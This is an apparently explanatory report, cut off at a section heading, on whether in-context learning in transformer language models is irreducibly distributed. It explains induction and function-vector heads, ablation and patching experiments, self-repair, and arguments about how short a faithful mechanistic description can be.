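# Is in-context learning irreducibly distributed across a neural network?

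## In-context learning and the parts of a transformer

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to perform a task that examples in its prompt specify, within a forward pass and with fixed weights. A language model is a neural network that takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. A forward pass is one run of the network from input text to output probabilities. The following prompt calls for in-context learning:

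```
The train was late and the seats were wet -> bar
We swam until the sun went down -> foo
The hotel had lost our booking -> bar
My sister laughed all through dinner -> foo
The film dragged on for hours ->
```

Each of the first four lines is a demonstration, or solved example, and the unsolved sentence at the end is the query. The correct continuation is "bar", the label for the unpleasant sentences. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) study prompts like this in three language models of three to four billion weights. They report that the models produce the correct label 96% of the time when given six demonstrations per label.

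The model must get the pairing between sentences and labels from the prompt rather than from its training. Programmers use "foo" and "bar" as placeholder names, so both words are common in training text, but neither has anything to do with bad hotels. Even if some web page had labelled cheerful sentences "foo" and the network had stored that pairing, it would answer the prompt above correctly but fail on a second prompt with the two labels swapped throughout, where the right answer is "foo". No fixed rule from sentences to labels gets both prompts right. When Gao and Gao swapped the labels, the other label became the more probable answer.

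Meaningful labels make a weaker test, because a model can label a complaint "negative" without using the demonstrations. To distinguish this from learning from the demonstrations, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped the demonstration labels, so that complaints were labelled "positive", but still scored answers against the ordinary labels. When every label was flipped, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's larger models at the time, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it was mostly following the demonstrations. The accuracy of small models hardly changed. Invented labels also worked mainly in large models in 2023, though Gao and Gao now find the mechanism for using them in a model with 0.6 billion weights. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*,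 find that predictions almost always depend on the labels in the prompt and that models can learn truly new tasks from it, but have difficulty overcoming preferences acquired in training.

Two kinds of learning happen here, on different timescales. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, describes them as an outer and an inner loop. In the outer loop, training adjusts the weights over a huge amount of text, and the network acquires many skills, including telling a pleasant sentence from an unpleasant one. In the inner loop, called in-context learning, the network applies those skills to whatever pattern the prompt contains. The weights don't change, and what the model has learned about "foo" exists only in the temporary values computed during that run.

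Brown and colleagues left open whether the inner loop learns a task from scratch or recognises one from training. For the prompt above, it seems to do some of each. The model learned the distinction between pleasant and unpleasant in training, and presumably also some general procedure for using demonstrations. Only the pairing of labels with classes is new, and one bit is enough to specify it once the relevant distinction is settled. Demonstrations do not supply a distinction the model lacks. Gao and Gao found that their models never learned to sort words by their third letter, however many solved examples the prompt contained.

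### From tokens to probabilities

The models in question are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer first exchanges each token for a vector, a long list of numbers, which it looks up in a table. From then on every token position has one running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Qwen3-4B, the model that Gao and Gao examine most closely, has 36 layers. Each layer adds to the stream twice, first through its attention heads and then through its MLP:

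$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors at all positions after layer $\ell$. The formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the vectors before each block. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever a layer writes there stays available to all later layers unless one of them writes the opposite.

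Attention heads move information between positions. For a position $t$, a head computes a query vector $q_t = W_Q h_t$. For each position $s$ up to and including $t$ it computes a key vector $k_s = W_K h_s$ and a value vector $v_s = W_V h_s$. The matrices $W$ are weights. (The "query vector" of a head has nothing to do with the query at the end of the prompt; the field uses the word for both.) The head then compares the query vector with every key and turns the scores into shares by a function called softmax:

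$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{u \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_u/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output at } t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. If three positions score 3, 0 and 0, the first receives 91% of the attention and the other two 4.5% each. Keys and query vectors thus settle where the head takes its information from, and values settle what it takes. The shares always add up to one, so a head with nothing to fetch still has to put its attention somewhere, and the usual resting place is the first token of the text.

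An MLP transforms each position's vector $h$ separately, using the formula $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. The inner layer typically has about four times as many entries as the residual stream.

These two facts constrain how any transformer can solve the foo/bar prompt. MLPs never mix positions, so attention heads must have carried everything that the vector at the final arrow contains about the demonstrations. Attention runs only backwards, so the words "The hotel had lost our booking" can receive nothing from the label that follows them. The label's position is therefore the earliest place where the sentence and its label can be combined. Gao and Gao find that the models do combine them there. Heads in the middle layers copy the sentence's class into the vector of its label. At the final arrow,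 heads in the upper layers then fetch the labels whose class matches that of the query.

Finally, the network multiplies the last position's vector by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. This report measures a model's confidence in the correct label by the margin, which is the log-probability of that label minus that of the alternative, in nats (natural-logarithm units). A margin of 0 means that both labels are equally likely, a margin of 2 nats means that the correct label is about seven times as likely as the wrong one ($e^2 \approx 7.4$), and a negative margin means that the wrong label is more likely. When each label is a single token, the margin equals the difference between their two logits, because the denominator of the softmax cancels.

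Since the final vector is a sum, the margin is also a sum, with one term for the token's own embedding and one for each head and each MLP. Gao and Gao added up these terms in Qwen3-4B and matched the model's margin with a mean error of 0.045 nats. But the sum includes only what each component writes directly into the answer. A head that copies a sentence's class into its label twenty layers before the end has no term of its own in the sum at the final arrow, even though the answer may still depend on it.

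### The induction mechanism

The best-understood piece of in-context learning needs just two attention heads in different layers. Take the sequence A B C A B, where the letters stand for any tokens. The pattern suggests that C comes next. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and adds a record of the token it finds there:

| Position | Token | Record from the previous-token head |
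|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | "preceded by A" |
| 3 | C | "preceded by B" |
| 4 | A | "preceded by C" |
| 5 | B | "preceded by A" |

In a later layer, an induction head computes its keys from these records and its query from the current token. At position 5 the current token is B, so the query matches only the key at position 3, which encodes "preceded by B". The head attends to position 3, reads the token C through that position's value vector, and raises the logit of C.

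The order of the layers matters because the record has to be in place before the induction head forms its keys. That is why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in transformers with two layers of attention and none in transformers with one. They also ran the two-layer model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still matched repeated tokens to their earlier occurrences. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as one that, on repeated random sequences, attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and makes that token more likely. Word pairs memorised from training would be useless on random tokens, so the heads are following a short algorithm that works for any A and B.

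Literal induction does not solve the foo/bar prompt. The current token is the final arrow, and every label, "foo" or "bar", came right after an arrow, so a head that matches only on the preceding token finds four equally good places to copy from. To choose among them, it has to match on something more abstract, such as the mood of the sentence before the arrow. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads do match similar items as well as identical ones, and that they might account for most in-context learning in large models. Their causal evidence covers only small models, and it concerns in-context learning in the wider sense that predictions improve as a text gets longer. Later experiments have tested how far the claim holds for tasks given by demonstrations.

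### Ablation, patching and circuits

To find out what a component does, researchers change its output and run the network again. In ablation, they replace the output with a reference value, commonly zero or the component's average over many prompts, to see what the model does worse without it. In activation patching, they copy an activation (any of the intermediate numbers computed during a run) from one run into another to see what information it carries. The two runs usually use prompts that differ in only one respect.

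An invented example shows the arithmetic. The first run uses the prompt above and has a margin of +2 nats for "bar" over "foo". The second run uses the same prompt with a different query, "The film flew by in minutes", and its margin, also measured as "bar" minus "foo", is −2 nats. Suppose a single head, H, writes most of the answer at the final arrow, and no later component reads H's output.

| Run | From H | From the rest | Margin of "bar" over "foo" |
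|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | +1.5 | +0.5 | +2 |
| Second prompt | −1.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| First prompt, H ablated to its average of 0 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| First prompt, H patched from the second | −1.5 | +0.5 | −1 |

Ablating H leaves a weak preference for the right label. Patching H reverses the answer, moving the margin from +2 to −1, although the whole prompt still supports "bar". The margins for the two prompts differ by 4 nats and the patch moves the margin by 3, so this one activation carries three quarters of the difference. Both prompts contain the same demonstrations, and the experiment can't detect anything that the two runs have in common.

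Ablations are harder to interpret in real networks because later layers respond to the change. If two heads carry the same information and either would suffice, ablating one may not hurt performance, but that doesn't mean the head does nothing. Ablating many heads at once, however, is likely to do some damage whichever heads one picks, so Gao and Gao compare each set of heads with random sets of the same size from the same layers.

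Researchers use many such experiments to assemble a circuit, a set of components and connections claimed to carry out a behaviour. The simplest example consists of the previous-token head, the induction head and the connection between them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives two tests for a proposed circuit. Ablating it should damage the behaviour, and replacing the activations of everything outside it should leave the behaviour intact. Few circuits pass both tests and are also small. By the survey's estimate, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour.

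The missing remainder is odd in one way, since nothing in these networks is hidden. Anyone can download Qwen3-4B, read all four billion weights and record every activation. But Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process, not what the weights do, and that trained networks do not divide naturally into heads, neurons or layers with one job each. Access alone also does not provide a short description of what a network does. Elhage and colleagues reduced a transformer with a single attention layer to tables that show how each token affects the next, and judged that no algorithmic mystery remained, but they added that the tables held far too much for anyone to keep in their head.

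One paragraph was enough to describe the computation for the sequence A B C A B. Some argue that in-context learning in general is spread so widely across the network, and changes so much with the context, that any accurate account would be nearly as long as the network's own calculation. Others reply that even a thousand components can together perform a simple computation. Although every weight can be inspected, people still disagree about whether a short, faithful account of what the weights do can exist.

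## What "irreducibly distributed" means

Someone who calls in-context learning irreducibly distributed may have any of four claims in mind:

- Spread: many components share the computation.
- Entanglement: nobody can state what one component contributes to the answer without mentioning the others.
- Irreducibility: no faithful description is much shorter than the network's own computation.
- Incomprehensibility: people could not follow the description even if they had it.

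None of the claims in the list entails the next, as a few hypothetical networks show. The claims seem to go from bad to worse, so it is easy to slip from one to the next without noticing.

Suppose that a hundred attention heads each add a little along the same direction in the residual stream, the one that raises the logit of "bar" and lowers that of "foo". An earlier layer has written a number $s$ into the stream, +1 if the demonstrations call for "bar" and −1 if they call for "foo". Each head reads $s$ and moves the margin by 0.02 nats, so with $k$ heads ablated to zero the margin of "bar" over "foo" is

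$$(100-k)\times 0.02\,s = (2-0.02k)\,s$$

Ablating one head lowers a margin of 2 nats to 1.98, and ablating thirty lowers it to 1.4, so the network still predicts the right label. This computation is thoroughly distributed, but every head does the same simple thing and the formula predicts the result of every ablation. The description is also short, because it needs only the direction that the heads read from, the direction they write to, and a list of the heads. If the residual stream has 2,000 entries and the heads' internal vectors have 100, the two directions take 4,000 numbers in all, while the hundred heads have 80 million weights (four matrices of 200,000 weights each).

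Heads can be entangled if the network is wired differently. Suppose each of 100 heads checks one word of the prompt, with head $n$ writing +1 if the $n$-th word starts with a capital letter and −1 if it doesn't. Later layers multiply the 100 signs and raise "bar" if the product is positive. We know what head 7 detects, but which label it supports depends on the other 99 signs, and flipping any one of them reverses its effect. The heads are entangled even though the rule can be stated in two sentences.

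Suppose a single MLP layer stores a lookup table of a million surnames, each labeled "foo" or "bar" by a coin toss. The computation is in one place and each entry has its own meaning, but the labels almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full million-bit list. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible lists, and fewer than $2^{999{,}980}$ descriptions are more than 20 bits shorter than the list, so fewer than one list in a million has such a description. A person could still follow the table as easily as a telephone directory.

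A description can also be short without helping people understand what it describes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat explanation as a kind of compression. For example, an equation and a starting point are enough to recompute all the positions of an ideal pendulum. But they add that a zip file does not obviously give more understanding than the original file. They also consider "alien concepts", which a network relies on but which have no workable translation into human concepts. A three-line rule stated in such concepts would refute irreducibility without helping anyone understand the network. They think interpretability research depends on the conjecture that networks contain few or no important concepts of this kind, but they offer no argument that it is true.

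| Invented case | Spread | Entangled | Irreducible | Incomprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hundred heads adding along one direction | yes | no | no | no |
| A hundred signs multiplied together | yes | yes | no | no |
| A random table in one layer | no | no | yes | no |
| A short rule in alien concepts | either | either | no | yes |

### How short is short?

Irreducibility comes in degrees. A network's weights take up $|M|$ bits, and $L_\varepsilon(M)$ is the length of the shortest description that matches the network to within error $\varepsilon$ on some range of prompts and interventions. The network is irreducible on that range if $L_\varepsilon(M)/|M|$ is close to one.

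Four billion weights at 16 bits each take up 8 gigabytes. A description a thousand times shorter would refute irreducibility, but it would still fill 8 megabytes, about as much text as ten long novels, and hardly anyone could keep it in mind. A description a millionth of the original length would fit on a few pages.

The permitted error matters a great deal. Training starts from random numbers, and traces of them presumably remain in the weights. No short description could reproduce those traces to the last digit, but nobody needs them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision. They point out that an explanation at maximal precision would capture a lot of noise, and that someone also has to choose how to measure precision.

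The size of a description should be compared with the size of the network, rather than with a list of the network's answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{25}$ possible prompts of just five tokens, so 8 gigabytes of weights are already an enormous compression of the model's behaviour. The question is whether anyone can compress the weights further. A description of one task could be shorter than the whole network just by leaving out unrelated information, such as French verbs, so the fair comparison is with the part of the network that works on the task.

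### The same dispute about smaller networks

Cognitive scientists and philosophers were arguing about distributed computation decades before language models. In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), Paul Smolensky described networks in which a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, each unit takes part in many patterns, and the pattern for a concept changes with context. In his example, the pattern for coffee in a cup includes a hot liquid touching porcelain, and the pattern for coffee in a can does not. Smolensky concluded that everyday concepts can describe such a system only approximately, never completely and precisely. But he thought a precise description does exist at the level of the units, so his claim is about what everyday concepts can express. It leaves open how long a description in other terms has to be.

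In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon drew the more drastic conclusion that if human memory works like the networks they trained, there are no beliefs as we ordinarily understand them. We ordinarily take beliefs to be functionally discrete, meaning that each can influence what we do, or stay idle, separately from the rest. For example, someone may have two reasons for going to the office and act on only one. They trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge sixteen sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", true or false. They then trained another network on the same sentences plus one more. Many of its weights differed from the first network's, and no identifiable part stored the additional sentence. They argued that it makes no sense to ask which stored sentence caused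 a given answer, since all the stored information is involved in every answer.

This argument supports only the step from spread to entanglement. The network has 16 × 4 + 4 = 68 connections, few enough to print on half a page, and its answers to the sixteen sentences take up sixteen bits.

Other philosophers disputed even the step to entanglement. Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel replied in 1994 with a worked counterexample in which contents share units and connections, yet one can be causally active while another is not. Andy Clark pointed to NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce English text. Its hidden units were hard to interpret individually, but when researchers grouped whole patterns of activity by similarity, the vowels separated from the consonants. Clark held that a network can have distinct parts at the level of patterns even if it has none at the level of units.

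### The opacity argument

The case against a short explanation of in-context learning joins these claims into a chain:

1. Many parts share the computation, and none of them is necessary.
2. What a part does depends on the other parts and on the prompt.
3. So a faithful description must be nearly as long as the network.
4. So better tools will not help.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, are similarly pessimistic about explaining AI models from their parts. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording have defended something close to (3) for trained networks in general.

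To refute (1), someone would have to find a small set of components that in-context learning requires and that can do the job alone. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* shows the second of these. It reports a circuit for in-context learning in Code Llama-13B, a programming model with 13 billion weights, that omits more than 99.96% of the connections between components and still matches the full model's performance. If (3) means that a description has to list nearly every connection in the network, this result is already strong evidence against it. But a description would also have to include what the connected components compute, and that part could still be long.

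A sparse circuit doesn't have to be localised, since its few connections may run through every layer. It doesn't have to be modular either, in the sense of working the same way whatever the rest of the network does. Yet the word "circuit" suggests something sparse, localised and modular. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, separate a similar set of properties, testing whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in it, and whether it is minimal. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that how to delineate circuits is the real problem, not an implementation detail. Pruning can also mislead. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) reports that pruning can achieve good results even on a nonsense task,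 and that components can play different roles in the pruned model than in the original.

The second half of (1), that no part is necessary, is easier to support and proves less. If two heads are interchangeable, neither is necessary, even though the pair performs the whole computation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports a comparable situation in language models, where a single task can have several structurally distinct circuits that are each faithful, sparse and complete. None of these circuits looks necessary, but each is small. The differences between them may not matter much. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests the common assumption that structurally different circuits are evidence of different mechanisms and, as its title indicates, rejects it.

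In one sense, (2) is true of every part of a network. An induction head copies different tokens in different prompts, but one rule covers all the cases. The premise matters only where no such rule exists, and knowing what a part does in one setting doesn't help predict what it does in another. To refute it, researchers would have to describe a part's role once, then correctly predict its effect on new prompts and when other parts are altered.

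Some recent evidence points that way. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, starts from Smolensky's point that concepts need not line up with single neurons, the entries of an MLP's inner layer. It finds that neurons nevertheless describe a model's computation as sparsely as features extracted by training a second network. In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire, presented the working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of weights. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, in 2023, and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. His preliminary estimate for the newer Qwen3-32B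 is roughly 90%, though the blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects, as Hindustan Times reports, that a neuron which recognises pointed objects could still be part of something quite different when it fires together with another neuron. Head 7 in the network of multiplied signs is such a case. It is clear what the head detects, but its contribution depends on the other heads. Even if Cammarata's percentages are right, they weaken (2) without refuting it, because they measure what neurons respond to, not what they contribute.

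How much parts depend on one another may also vary with the size of the intervention. *Poking and Editing the Circuits* describes a toy network with two subcircuits that match its outputs equally well. Changing nodes outside a subcircuit had little effect as long as the new values stayed within their normal range. When the values were far outside that range, the excluded nodes disrupted the behaviour, and every subcircuit failed to predict the full network. A toy network is weak evidence about language models, but this one shows that (2) can be nearly false for ordinary inputs and true for extreme interventions.

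(1) and (2) together don't imply (3). If every head in the network of multiplied signs had two spare copies, and later layers took a majority vote among each set of three, then no head would be necessary and each head's contribution would depend on the others, but the network's description would be only one clause longer.

For (3) to be true, the dependences between the parts must follow no rule much shorter than the weights, and neither (1) nor (2) implies this. A hundred heads have 100 individual effects, 4,950 possible pairwise interactions and $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, combinations that one could ablate. If the interactions follow a rule, the rule can describe them without listing each one. If they don't, the weights themselves may be the shortest description. This premise is hard to support directly. One short description that passes the tests would refute (3), but years of failed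 searches show only that nobody has found one, and no general procedure computes the length of the shortest description of a given object.

Whether (4) follows from (3) depends on which descriptions (3) covers. If researchers have shown only that descriptions in terms of heads and neurons are long, a better tool might find units that allow shorter ones. Researchers increasingly look for more abstract or more distributed units, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes. (4) follows only if descriptions are long in every vocabulary, including those nobody has thought of yet. Even that would rule out only a short explanation. The table of a million surnames has no short description, but people could still use it with a search tool.

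## How many attention heads in-context learning needs

According to premise (1) of the opacity argument, many parts share the computation behind in-context learning and none of them is necessary. Researchers have tested this mostly by ablating attention heads. The results depend heavily on how researchers measure in-context learning and whether they remove heads one at a time or in groups.

### Induction heads

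In 2022, the leading candidate for a part necessary to in-context learning was the induction head. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning by how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model gives the 500th token about 1.5 times as much probability as the 50th, on a geometric average.

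The coincidence in timing is weak evidence because, as the researchers acknowledge, the models might at that point be learning to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together. So they changed the architecture to let each head blend a token's key with the key of the token before it, which makes a separate previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer transformers got much better at in-context learning, which they otherwise never do, and deeper ones improved earlier than usual.

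The best evidence came from ablating heads one at a time in small models. In small transformers without MLPs, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads. Ablations also impaired in-context learning in small transformers with MLPs, but Olsson and colleagues called that result only suggestive, because heads and MLPs working together could account for part of the learning. For their large models they had no ablations, only the same jump during training and some striking attention patterns. One head in a model with 13 billion weights was tested on lines like "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number stands for the kinds of words in the line, and it put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right kind. That is close to what the foo/bar prompt requires, but an attention pattern doesn't show whether the model needs the head. They also conceded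 that large models have room for other mechanisms built from several heads, which could matter more than induction.

### Function-vector heads

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector (FV) heads, a competing proposed explanation for in-context learning. The outputs of FV heads add up to a vector that can make a model perform a task without demonstrations. The paper covers 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights and 48 to 1,200 heads each.

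To score a head for induction, they gave the model 50 random tokens twice in a row. The score is the average share of attention that the head, at each token of the second copy, gives to the token that followed it in the first. For the FV score they took prompts with ten demonstrations and shuffled the labels, so that the demonstrations no longer specified the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average output on intact prompts for the same task:

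$$S_{FV} = P(y \mid \tilde p,\ a := \bar a) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $y$ the correct answer, $a$ the head's output and $\bar a$ its average on intact prompts. If the replacement raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 14%, the head scores 0.04 on that prompt. For the ablations, they chose the FV heads by their scores on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others.

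Induction heads and FV heads are mostly different. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both induction score and FV score, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. But the two scores are correlated. In most of the models, a typical FV head has a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranks in the same range on FV score.

Yin and Steinhardt then ablated the highest-scoring heads of each kind, from 1% to 20% of all heads, by replacing their outputs with averages. Removing FV heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the difference grew with model size. Removing induction heads still did more harm than removing random heads, consistent with earlier studies that called them essential. To test whether the overlap between the two kinds explained this harm, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablation but spared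 every induction head that was also in the top 2% of FV heads. In models with more than a billion weights, removing the remaining induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing FV heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious harm. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

The ranking depends on the measure. Induction heads mattered more than FV heads for the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token in models with more than 345 million weights, though less clearly in the largest. So Olsson and colleagues may well have been right about the quantity they measured, but it isn't the ability to perform a task from demonstrations. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds the same split in a conventional model, a model that gained layers during training and a model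 that runs the same layers repeatedly. The last two rely more on induction heads than the conventional model does.

Some heads also change type during training. In the seven Pythia models, which have public snapshots from throughout training, induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and FV heads at around step 16,000. Many of the later FV heads start with high induction scores, which fall as their FV scores rise. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They suggest that induction is an early, simpler version of the FV mechanism, though this doesn't explain the FV heads that never had a high induction score. Alternatively, the heads that change may do both jobs at once, with their attention becoming less focused on induction as they take on more. But then FV heads that do no induction should matter less, and the ablations show that they matter a lot.

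The result partly supports premise (1) and partly counts against it. Two percent of the heads in a model with 1,024 heads is about 20, which is a small share of the network but still more than one head. The experiment cannot distinguish whether these heads do different jobs or the same one. They also don't all push the output in the same direction. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) separates heads that write in favour of the demonstrated answer from "cancellers" that write against it. Removing the cancellers from three Pythia models raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, so a head can have a real effect on in-context learning and still make the model perform worse.

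For some tasks, a few heads are indispensable. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) uses demonstrations of addition in which every answer is one too high, such as "2+2=5". The model continued the pattern correctly 86% of the time. With six heads ablated, it solved every problem by ordinary addition instead. Each of the six contributed a different piece of the "+1", and none was an FV head.

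### Induction over roles

A head that scores low on copying random tokens might still perform induction on something more abstract. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for such heads in Llama3-70B. They gave the model two examples of a pattern of arbitrary tokens, either ABA ("lamp fork lamp") or ABB ("lamp fork fork"), and an unfinished third example. The model completed the third example correctly 95% of the time.

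They propose that the model does this in three stages. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the tokens within a line and record each one's role, A or B. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the earlier lines to predict the role that comes next. In later layers, retrieval heads find the token with that role in the current line and copy it.

Their patching test separates roles from tokens neatly. Consider these two prompts, with the lines separated by slashes:

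```
lamp fork lamp / moss kite moss / ruby sand ->
fork lamp lamp / kite moss moss / sand ruby ->
```

The first prompt follows ABA and the second ABB, but the right answer to both is "ruby". Yang and colleagues copied a head's output from the second run into the first. If the head carries the token "ruby", the answer should not change. If it carries the role, the model should apply ABB to "ruby sand" and answer "sand", which is wrong for both prompts. They found heads whose outputs pushed the model towards "sand", in early layers at the last word of each demonstration and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. In a second test, they identified the retrieval heads by keeping the rule fixed and swapping the two words of the unfinished line.

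When they ablated the heads of any one stage, starting with those that had the largest effects, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead ablated the least relevant heads from the same layers, they had to remove nearly all the heads in the model to cause the same drop. They conclude that the heads are both necessary and sufficient, where "sufficient" means that patching them changes the answer in the predicted way. Nobody showed that these heads could do the task with the rest of the network disabled.

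The scores for symbolic induction heads hardly correlate with those for ordinary induction heads (r = 0.13), but they correlate strongly with a measure of FV heads (r = 0.82). So Olsson and colleagues' guess that large models perform a more abstract kind of induction may be right about the computation but wrong about which heads carry it out. The heads only approximately match a symbolic program, because the outputs that are supposed to encode only roles also keep some information about the particular tokens.

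*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tests the link to function vectors in a smaller model, Gemma 2-2B. Adding a function vector to prompts without demonstrations raised accuracy on ABA from 1% to 86%. Ablating nine retrieval heads cut this to 13%, while ablating seven symbolic induction heads cut it to 65%. On ABB, ablating the symbolic induction heads made no difference. The vector can partly or wholly replace the output of the symbolic induction heads, but the model still needs the retrieval heads to turn a role into a word.

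### Heads that hide each other

Yin and Steinhardt and Yang and colleagues removed heads in groups. Removing one head at a time, as Olsson and colleagues did, can give a very different picture, and they warned that heads which do similar things may mask each other's importance. Suppose that two heads, G and H, both fetch the label "bar" in the foo/bar prompt, and that each writes a signal of 0.9 into the residual stream. A later MLP adds the signals $g$ and $h$ together, but its response levels off at 1. The rest of the network slightly favours "foo", so the margin of "bar" over "foo" is

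$$m = 2.5 \times \min(1,\ g+h) - 0.5$$

| Heads ablated to zero | $g+h$ | Margin in nats | Probability of "bar" against "foo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.8 | +2.00 | 88% |
| G | 0.9 | +1.75 | 85% |
| H | 0.9 | +1.75 | 85% |
| G and H | 0 | −0.50 | 38% |

The model loses 0.25 nats when either G or H is removed alone. Removing both loses 2.5 nats, rather than the 0.5 expected from adding the two effects, and flips the answer. The heads are redundant, so once G is gone, removing H loses 2.25 nats, nine times as much as before. Someone who ranked all heads by their individual effects could easily discard both of the heads that produce the answer.

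In this example, H behaves the same whether or not G is present. In real models, later components often change their output when an earlier one is missing, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a Chinchilla model with 7 billion weights. The task was factual recall, such as naming an athlete's sport, rather than in-context learning. They measured how much each attention layer's output directly adds to the logit of the top answer, and how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts. The logit should fall by at least the direct contribution, since later layers also lose an input, but for most layers it fell by less.

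In one case, removing the output of attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit, so a layer that directly adds 1 to the logit would appear to add only 0.3 when removed. It isn't obvious why the network compensates like this, since no layer goes missing in normal use and the network was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

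Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* extends the finding to single heads, several families of models and ordinary text. In these settings the repair is incomplete and varies greatly from prompt to prompt, though it sometimes more than makes up for the loss. Rushing and Nanda trace part of the repair to the normalisation step, which can enlarge the remaining contributions when one disappears.

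*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that part of what looks like self-repair comes from components that already counteract each other in the intact model, rather than from a reaction to damage. Suppose one head adds 2 nats to the margin and a later head always subtracts half of whatever the first wrote, so that together they add 1 nat. If we remove the first head, the second has nothing to subtract from, and the margin falls by 1 nat instead of 2, although nothing has taken over the missing head's work. Opposition of this kind is common. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) finds that in five of seven model families each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote, during normal operation and on nearly all tokens.

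Some heads are also genuine backups for others. GPT-2 small can complete "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary", using heads that copy the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes those heads and finds that the contribution of a known backup head triples, from 0.07 to 0.21, while a random head's contribution stays near zero. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removes ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one by one and finds that the backup response grows while the opposition from other heads falls almost to zero.

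There is less direct evidence of repair in in-context learning. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B can compensate for the loss of some induction heads on tasks that depend on meaning. A model's redundancy also seems to depend on its training. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), ablating two previous-token heads brought a conventionally trained model's accuracy close to zero, while two models with different training lost accuracy gradually.

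### From "no head is necessary" to "no explanation exists"

Results like these can seem to support the opacity argument:

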